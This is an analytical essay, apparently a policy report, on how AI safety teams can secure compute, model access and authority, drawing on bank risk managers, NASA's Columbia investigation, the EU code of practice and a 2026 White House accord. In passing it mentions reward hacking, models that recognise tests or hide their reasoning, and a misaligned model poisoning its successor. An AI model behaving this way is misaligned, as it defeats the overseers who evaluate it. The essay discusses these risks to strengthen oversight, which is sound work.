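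The researchers attributed the difference to four skills. Trailblazing is finding new uses for one's expertise, and toolmaking is building tools that spread it. Teamwork is learning from other departments and showing them why the expertise is relevant, and translation is helping decision makers understand technical material. Saxon's risk managers were strong in all four skills, while Anglo's were strong in only some of them.

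In *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?* (2015), Hall, Mikes and Millo studied risk managers at two UK-based banks over five years. They tracked how the risk managers built personal connections with decision makers and how they adopted, used and rebuilt their tools. Earlier accounting research had explained experts' influence mainly by their place in the organization and their personal connections. Hall and his colleagues argued that tools were central too, because experts inside a company compete for managers' limited attention.

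Suppose a bank's risk managers devise a score for large loans. If they calculate it themselves and send it to the lending department once a quarter, lenders may file it unread. If they build it with the lenders, adjust it when it misjudges a kind of customer the lenders know well, and explain it to the people who approve loans, the score can become part of every approval. The risk managers then influence loans they never see, even though they have no new right to block them.

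An AI safety team could do something similar with a test for reward hacking. If model builders trust the test and run it at every checkpoint, they will act on its results before anyone has to escalate a dispute. The team needs access to checkpoints to build the test, and it needs the builders' time to fit the test to their work. It would struggle to do either if it met the builders only at the final review.

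Two banks are a small sample, and the risk group's influence may partly be a cause of its contact with business managers as well as a result. Managers who already respected the group would have been more willing to meet with it and try its tools. An influential group can also be wrong. A mistake in a popular risk score can spread through the whole bank, and risk managers who want lenders to keep using a score have a reason not to make it too inconvenient. This would be a serious danger for an AI safety team, since the easiest test to get builders to adopt is one that their model passes.

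### NASA's safety offices

Before the Columbia accident, NASA had twice given its safety staff more formal standing after a disaster. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) shows that the staff gained little independence as a result. An early reliability office, which depended on the human space flight programme for money, had disappeared from the organization charts by 1963. After a fire killed three astronauts in a ground test in 1967, Congress required separate safety offices at headquarters and at each space flight centre, but their funding remained tied to the programmes they oversaw.

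The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. The commission that investigated the accident recommended a safety office with direct authority across the whole agency and enough staff of its own. NASA created the office that summer but didn't give its head direct authority. In 1990 government auditors warned that the safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. The auditors recommended central funding, which NASA had still not introduced in 2003.

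By then, shuttle managers bought safety services from the centres, and how much safety work a programme got depended partly on its budget. Before every launch, the headquarters safety office signed a certificate that the shuttle was ready to fly. But one manager in Houston advised the shuttle programme on safety, represented both his centre and headquarters, and organized the safety review before launch, so he was in effect assessing his own work.

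The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this left safety staff with two bad options: rubber-stamp the programme's engineering, or try to win an argument in a meeting where the other side "almost always has more information and analytic capability". Aghion and Tirole's model of informed subordinates predicts a similar result for a reviewer who has the right to object but not the means to investigate.

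### The foam strike on Columbia

On 16 January 2003, 81.9 seconds after the shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had come off on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing to be taken in orbit, but shuttle managers refused. The engineers then had to show that the crew was in danger without the pictures that might have proved it. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

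The engineers' main tool for estimating the damage was a computer model called Crater. The foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for. The engineers who ran the model had recently taken over the job from a more experienced team in California. Nobody consulted that team, and safety staff provided no additional checks. The engineers' briefing took 40 minutes, but the managers in charge of the mission received it as a three-minute item.

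Safety staff attended meetings of the team that studied the foam, the Mission Evaluation Room and the management team, but were largely silent in all three. The Board attributed their silence to a lack of capability and resources independent of the shuttle programme. They could speak at the meetings, but they had no analysis of their own to present.

More access would have helped, but it might not have been enough. Some engineers described serious concerns in emails that never reached the management team. Distance and rank separated these engineers from the decision. In the terms of the earlier worked example, they had a reasonable chance of finding the flaw but very little chance of getting managers to act on it.

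The danger also looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. The Board acknowledged that engineers had received mixed signals, since flights with foam damage were followed by flights without any. NASA flew 87 missions between its recovery from Challenger and the loss of Columbia, and its safety offices depended on the programme throughout. Investigating one disaster can show how that dependence may have contributed, but not how much it raised the risk.

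### The Board's remedy

The Board recommended both resources and authority for safety oversight. It wanted an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards, analyse its hazards, decide which events counted as abnormal and verify that a shuttle was ready for launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Separately, the headquarters safety office would get its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. Warwick, writing for the aviation news site FlightGlobal, quoted Board member Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

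The new authority would also have had sole power to grant waivers, which let a shuttle fly with a part that did not meet requirements. NASA listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy a shuttle and its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. A safety office that can only comment on waivers has to persuade shuttle managers separately on each of thousands of items. Under the Board's plan, the managers would instead have had to persuade the authority to grant each waiver.

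The Board based this partly on the US Navy, whose nuclear-powered ships had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Navy separates both technical authority and funding from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. In its reactor programme, however, the engineers who own the technical requirements are also responsible for safety, rather than a separate office that watches them. This gives some support to the view that where safety staff sit in an organisation matters less than their control over technical decisions, but the Navy's engineers have that control as a formal right.

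The Board's other model was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the US Air Force. It had about 2,200 technical staff, its own laboratories and no schedule to meet. Its reviews began with the design requirements and continued until after the flight. The Air Force rockets it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Some of that gap may come from differences between the rockets or their customers, so the gap is at best a rough indication of what early, well-funded checking achieves.

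NASA strengthened its technical capacity first. NASA (2004) reported that its new Engineering and Safety Center was carrying out independent tests, analysis and reviews across the agency. Safety staff could therefore get evidence that the shuttle programme had not produced, but a centre's testing and review role does not by itself give it the right to refuse a waiver.

### What carries over to AI companies

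The danger of depending on the programme for money is probably the lesson that applies best to AI safety teams. OpenAI's Superalignment team had to ask executives for extra compute, and the vice president who told the team when its requests were refused also ran the research that competed for the same chips. A safety team that needs a model team's chips to test that team's model is in much the same position as NASA's safety offices.

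NASA's solution is harder for AI companies to copy. NASA headquarters oversees many programmes and can fund a safety office without asking the shuttle managers. At an AI company, the chief executive usually wants the next model as much as the people building it do. If the chief executive funded a safety team directly, a rival research team couldn't take its money, but the chief executive still could. A budget that only the board of directors could cut would come closer to what the Columbia investigators had in mind.

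The Board criticized NASA for making engineers prove that Columbia was in danger, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe. This principle also applies to AI companies. OpenAI follows it by requiring staff to clear a serious alert within 30 minutes or pause the activity. Two employees reportedly said that OpenAI had earlier tested models quickly so that they could ship on time, a practice that did not follow the principle.

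NASA's experience with foam also shows the danger of gradual concessions. The shuttle's designers had not expected foam to hit it. After the first strikes did no serious harm, engineers treated them as normal, and each larger piece that caused no disaster made the next seem acceptable. OpenAI accepted a loss of monitorability in Astra without naming a limit to further losses. Unless somebody outside the model team sets that limit in advance, the successful launch of one hard-to-monitor model could be used to justify launching another.

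Outside evaluators at AI companies work at a much smaller scale than the Aerospace Corporation. Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal tools, but it had already chosen the design of the models they examined. They may be as skilled as rocket inspectors, but six people can't follow every training run from planning to release.

The bank evidence applies less well to AI safety teams. Large American banks operate under detailed supervision, and those with at least $50 billion in assets must have a chief risk officer, according to Banking Dive. It says the role has grown partly because of stricter standards a US regulator issued in 2014, after the years that Ellul and Yerramilli studied. Even so, it describes influencing decisions as the "ultimate challenge" for these officers, so legally requiring the post evidently doesn't determine how much influence it carries.

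Pay is also a doubtful measure of a safety chief's standing. At a bank, a risk officer who earns nearly as much as the top traders probably has some influence over them. But AI companies pay scarce researchers very well whatever they work on, so a safety chief's large salary may show only that a competitor wanted to hire them.

The most important difference is that risk is harder to measure at AI companies. Banks know which loans went unpaid, and researchers can compare how far the shares of 72 firms fell on each firm's worst days. Even NASA could fire foam at a wing panel to see whether the panel broke, as the investigators did. AI companies have no agreed measure of how close a model came to causing serious harm, and their tests become less reliable when a model recognizes them or hides its reasoning. A bank's risk officer can justify turning down a deal by pointing to a rival's losses,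 but a safety team that keeps a dangerous model from being trained may never be able to show that the model would have been dangerous.

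## Rules and commitments that guarantee access

The investigators of the Columbia shuttle accident wanted NASA's safety staff to have money and information that shuttle managers couldn't take away. A law, or a public promise specific enough for outsiders to check, could give AI safety teams the same protection. The European Union has come closest to such a law so far.

### The European code of practice

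The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model could do so if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the detailed safety rules were drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them.

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) contains rules on access to resources and information. It is part of a voluntary code of practice released on 10 July 2025. A company that signs the code has to decide who is responsible for the risks of its models. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says they can include executives, operational teams and internal or outside auditors. Under Measure 8.2, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) paraphrases it, those responsible should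 get "appropriate human, financial and computational resources" and access to information.

Under the chapter, model evaluators should also have adequate access to the model, including where appropriate its chain of thought, its activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should get enough time to design and debug their tests, and enough compute for long or repeated runs. A company also has to bring in independent evaluators, unless it can't find anyone qualified or the new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

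On paper, this covers most of what OpenAI's Superalignment team and NASA's safety offices lacked. But the chapter doesn't specify how much compute is "appropriate" or "adequate". If a company gives its safety staff 1% of its compute and calls that appropriate, a regulator who disagrees has to show what the staff could have found with more. The duty also covers only people who have a responsibility for risk. The Superalignment team studied how to control AI that didn't exist yet, so OpenAI could probably have argued that the duty didn't cover that team.

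Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act but can show compliance in other ways. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, get access to models, order recalls and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

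These powers are four months old, so there is little experience to judge them by. But they give the Commission a legal right to see a model even when its maker would rather not show it, a right that Britain's AI Security Institute lacked when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

A company could make Measure 8.2 much more precise. Signatories have to write a safety framework, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the perspective of an imaginary developer, includes a section on allocating resources. A real developer could specify staff numbers or chip hours in that section, and the Commission could then compare these figures with what the team received.

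### The White House accord

The American commitments are newer and weaker. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

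Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, "empower an internal team" to check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive reports from the other three layers. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the agreement's text.

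The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met the administration's AI task force. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, adds that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

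Neither the four layers nor the deadlines give the internal team any compute, or give the team or the auditor a right to see a particular model. A team could argue that the accord implies some access, because staff can't monitor alignment during training without it. But a company could meet the December deadline by renaming an existing team and signing a contract with an auditor who sees nothing until the following summer. NASA did something similar when it created a new safety office after Challenger.

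The accord may help more with reporting. OpenAI's directors learned about the missing safety review in India only by chance. A committee that regularly receives reports from the internal team and the auditor wouldn't depend on chance, provided executives don't edit the reports first.

A weak commitment can also replace a stronger one. OpenAI says its pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce fulfill the accord, a claim Mowshowitz considers plausible. But OpenAI didn't mention Altman's 12 September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access, and Mowshowitz suspects that the company is backing away from it. The accord requires only that a company "partner with" an evaluator, which is much easier than treating one like an employee.

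### Amodei's plan for evaluators inside companies

In September, Amodei promised to let evaluators work inside Anthropic and compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside bank employees. But as Gyges objected, Anthropic can revoke METR's access, while a bank can't send its supervisors away.

Legislation could remove this weakness. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that a law on frontier AI should cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and the overall pace of development. He wants a federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes much of Amodei's reasoning but strongly agrees on both points.

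A legal duty to admit evaluators would still leave open who chooses and pays them. If the company does both, it can replace a difficult evaluator with a more lenient one without breaking the law. Embedded evaluators also don't automatically get the company's own safety staff more chips or earlier access to models, though they could report shortages or delays.

Without a law, Amodei relies on competition for employees. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. Altman made his September pledge in response to Anthropic's, which is some evidence that companies copy each other's commitments, though competition seems to have been more effective at securing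 the pledge than the access itself.

### Calls for a third of the research budget

OpenAI made its 20% promise on its own initiative. Three months later, in October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty other researchers published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Later that month, a group of Chinese and Western scientists made a similar request of leading AI developers.

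No frontier company is known to have adopted the one-third share. The closest public figure comes from Anthropic, which put safety work at about 6% of its research and development compute during one week in July 2026. The two numbers measure different things, because Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues asked for a share of money, which also pays for salaries, and included work on ethical use. But these differences can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 6% and 33%.

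Companies have mostly preferred looser language. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying AI risks, addressing them and informing the public about them. This may well be true, but nobody could disprove it, because Amodei didn't say what counts as effort or how large a fraction is substantial.

### What a compute promise has to specify

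The dispute over OpenAI's 20% compute pledge shows the problem with announcing a percentage without explaining how to calculate it. The table gives an example of each term that a checkable promise needs.

| Term | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Base | All compute the company uses, rented or owned | The company calls some research "product work" and owes less |
| Period | Every quarter, with some carry-over | The team waits years for most of its chips |
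| Hardware | The same mix of chips as other research | The team gets the oldest machines |
| Priority | Equal cuts for all research in a shortage | Safety research loses its chips first |
| Safety work | Projects the safety team chooses, with required monitoring listed separately | Monitoring uses up the whole budget |
| Audit | An outsider compares the company's and the team's records | Each side publishes its own number |

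When a company promises a percentage of its compute to safety work, it can shrink the amount it owes by changing what counts toward the total. Suppose a company uses 50 units of compute for research and 50 to serve customers, and promises safety work 10% of its research compute, or 5 units. If it reclassifies 20 units of research as product work, research compute falls to 30 units and the promise to 3, even if those 20 units are still used for the same work. A promise of 5% of all the company's compute would also equal 5 units, but reclassification wouldn't reduce it.

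To account for the quality of hardware, an auditor can weight each hour of chip time by how much work the chip does:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i q_i h_i^S}{\sum_i q_i h_i}$$

Here $s$ is the safety team's share, $h_i^S$ is the hours it used chips of type $i$, $h_i$ is the hours everyone used them, and $q_i$ is the speed of that type relative to the newest chip. If the company runs new chips for 60 hours and old chips, which are a third as fast, for 40 hours, a safety team that gets 10 of the old-chip hours has 10% of the total hours but only $3.33/73.33$, or about 4.5%, of the computing.

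The rule for dividing compute during a shortage could matter most. Suppose safety research normally gets 10 of 100 units of compute, and a product launch suddenly takes 30. Safety research keeps nothing if its compute is cut first, 7 units if all work is cut in proportion, and 10 if its full share is guaranteed. A team testing checkpoints from a training run can't simply wait for its compute to be restored, because the run may be over by then.

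A company's promise of compute to its safety team is easier to audit if it specifies a fixed number of chip hours, since the team can count them itself. But a fixed number soon becomes a small share of a growing company's compute. To check a promised percentage, someone has to know the company's total, and Anthropic regards information about compute as commercially sensitive. An embedded evaluator could see the total and publish only whether the team received its share.

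Dean and Larsen estimate that a strict audit could be wrong by about 6%, which is larger than a promised compute share of 3% or 5%. But they were designing an audit for companies that might hide capabilities research. Safety staff have no reason to hide a shortfall in their own compute, so an auditor who compares their records with the company's could probably be more precise. That assumes the staff can talk to the auditor without fear, which is less certain after OpenAI's dismissals in October.

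### What an access promise has to specify

A promise of "employee-like access" is vague because employees have different levels of access. Someone in sales can't open the training records, and an engineer on one model may not be allowed to see another. The promise would be more useful if it named a group for comparison, such as the staff who build the model, and let an auditor check that the safety team's accounts have the same permissions.

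The promise should also specify which models it covers. If it covers only models the company plans to release, it leaves out those the company keeps for itself. Apollo Research warns that a misaligned model in internal use might try to poison its successor. A tester who saw only the successor might not be able to trace the poisoning. The promise should therefore apply from the first checkpoint or the first internal use, whichever comes earlier, and state which versions, activations and training records are included.

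Some tests require more than being able to see a model. The study of o3, for instance, depended on permission to retrain the checkpoints. A commitment to give a safety team access therefore needs to list what the team may do with a model and how much compute the team will get.

Timing is the easiest part to measure. A company's computers can record when the builders first tested a checkpoint and when the safety team could first open it. If a run produces nine checkpoints and the safety team can open eight of them within two days of the builders' first test, the company can publish that figure without revealing anything about the model's design. A team that gets only the finished model would score at most one out of nine.

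Companies need some room to refuse access, because a model without safeguards would be dangerous if it leaked or were stolen. They could require evaluators to work on company machines, although the company could then watch what they test. They might also have to suspend access in an emergency. A good commitment would limit the length of any suspension and require a written reason, which could go to the board committee that each company is supposed to set up under the accord. An outside evaluator should also be free to announce that it has lost access.

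### Whether a fixed share wastes chips

Chips are expensive and scarce, and a safety team may not always have a good use for a guaranteed share. Extra chips wouldn't have helped Leike's team automate alignment research with GPT-4, for example. A team with a guaranteed budget may also run weak experiments because it doesn't have to defend them.

The team can solve part of this problem by lending the chips it isn't using. A team guaranteed 10 units that needs only 6 this quarter could lend the other 4 and get them back on request. The borrowers should be people running short experiments, because a large training run can't easily give up chips halfway through. Google Brain's old credit system worked somewhat like this.

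The chips also don't have to come from research on the next model, since in Gan's model it is better to take them from customers early on. This supports a large allocation to safety at the start more than a constant percentage. A sensible promise might combine a modest quarterly minimum with a larger reserve that the team can draw on when it has a project ready. The company would lose some flexibility, but the guarantee is meant to limit it, because the Superalignment team's experience suggests that executives with full flexibility may use it to refuse the safety team's requests.

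### Whether companies can relabel their work

A company could also meet its target by counting product work that happens to make its models safer. The phrase "safety and ethical use" in the one-third proposal is broad enough to allow this.

Westover and Sheffield's rule of counting doubtful work as capabilities research would also work for a safety minimum, where doubtful work wouldn't count towards the target. But the rule could hurt a safety team. Working on graders and tests that model builders also want is probably the best way for safety staff to become useful to them, as Saxon's risk managers were to the rest of their bank. If that work doesn't count towards the minimum, a company has a reason to assign it to someone else and leave the safety team with research that no builder needs.

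Suppose a safety team uses 4 units for research on hidden goals and 6 for graders. Under the strict rule, a company that promised 10 units still owes 6. It could provide them, or move the grader project to a model team and use that project's 6 units for more research on hidden goals. The second option meets the target without any extra units, but the safety team loses its regular contact with the people who train the model.

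Separate targets would reduce the temptation to count work that also helps the product as safety research. The company could guarantee 4 units for research that clearly concerns safety and report work that serves both purposes separately, naming the team that chose each project. An outside evaluator could then check a sample of projects by asking who proposed them and whether the company would have funded them if they hadn't helped the product.
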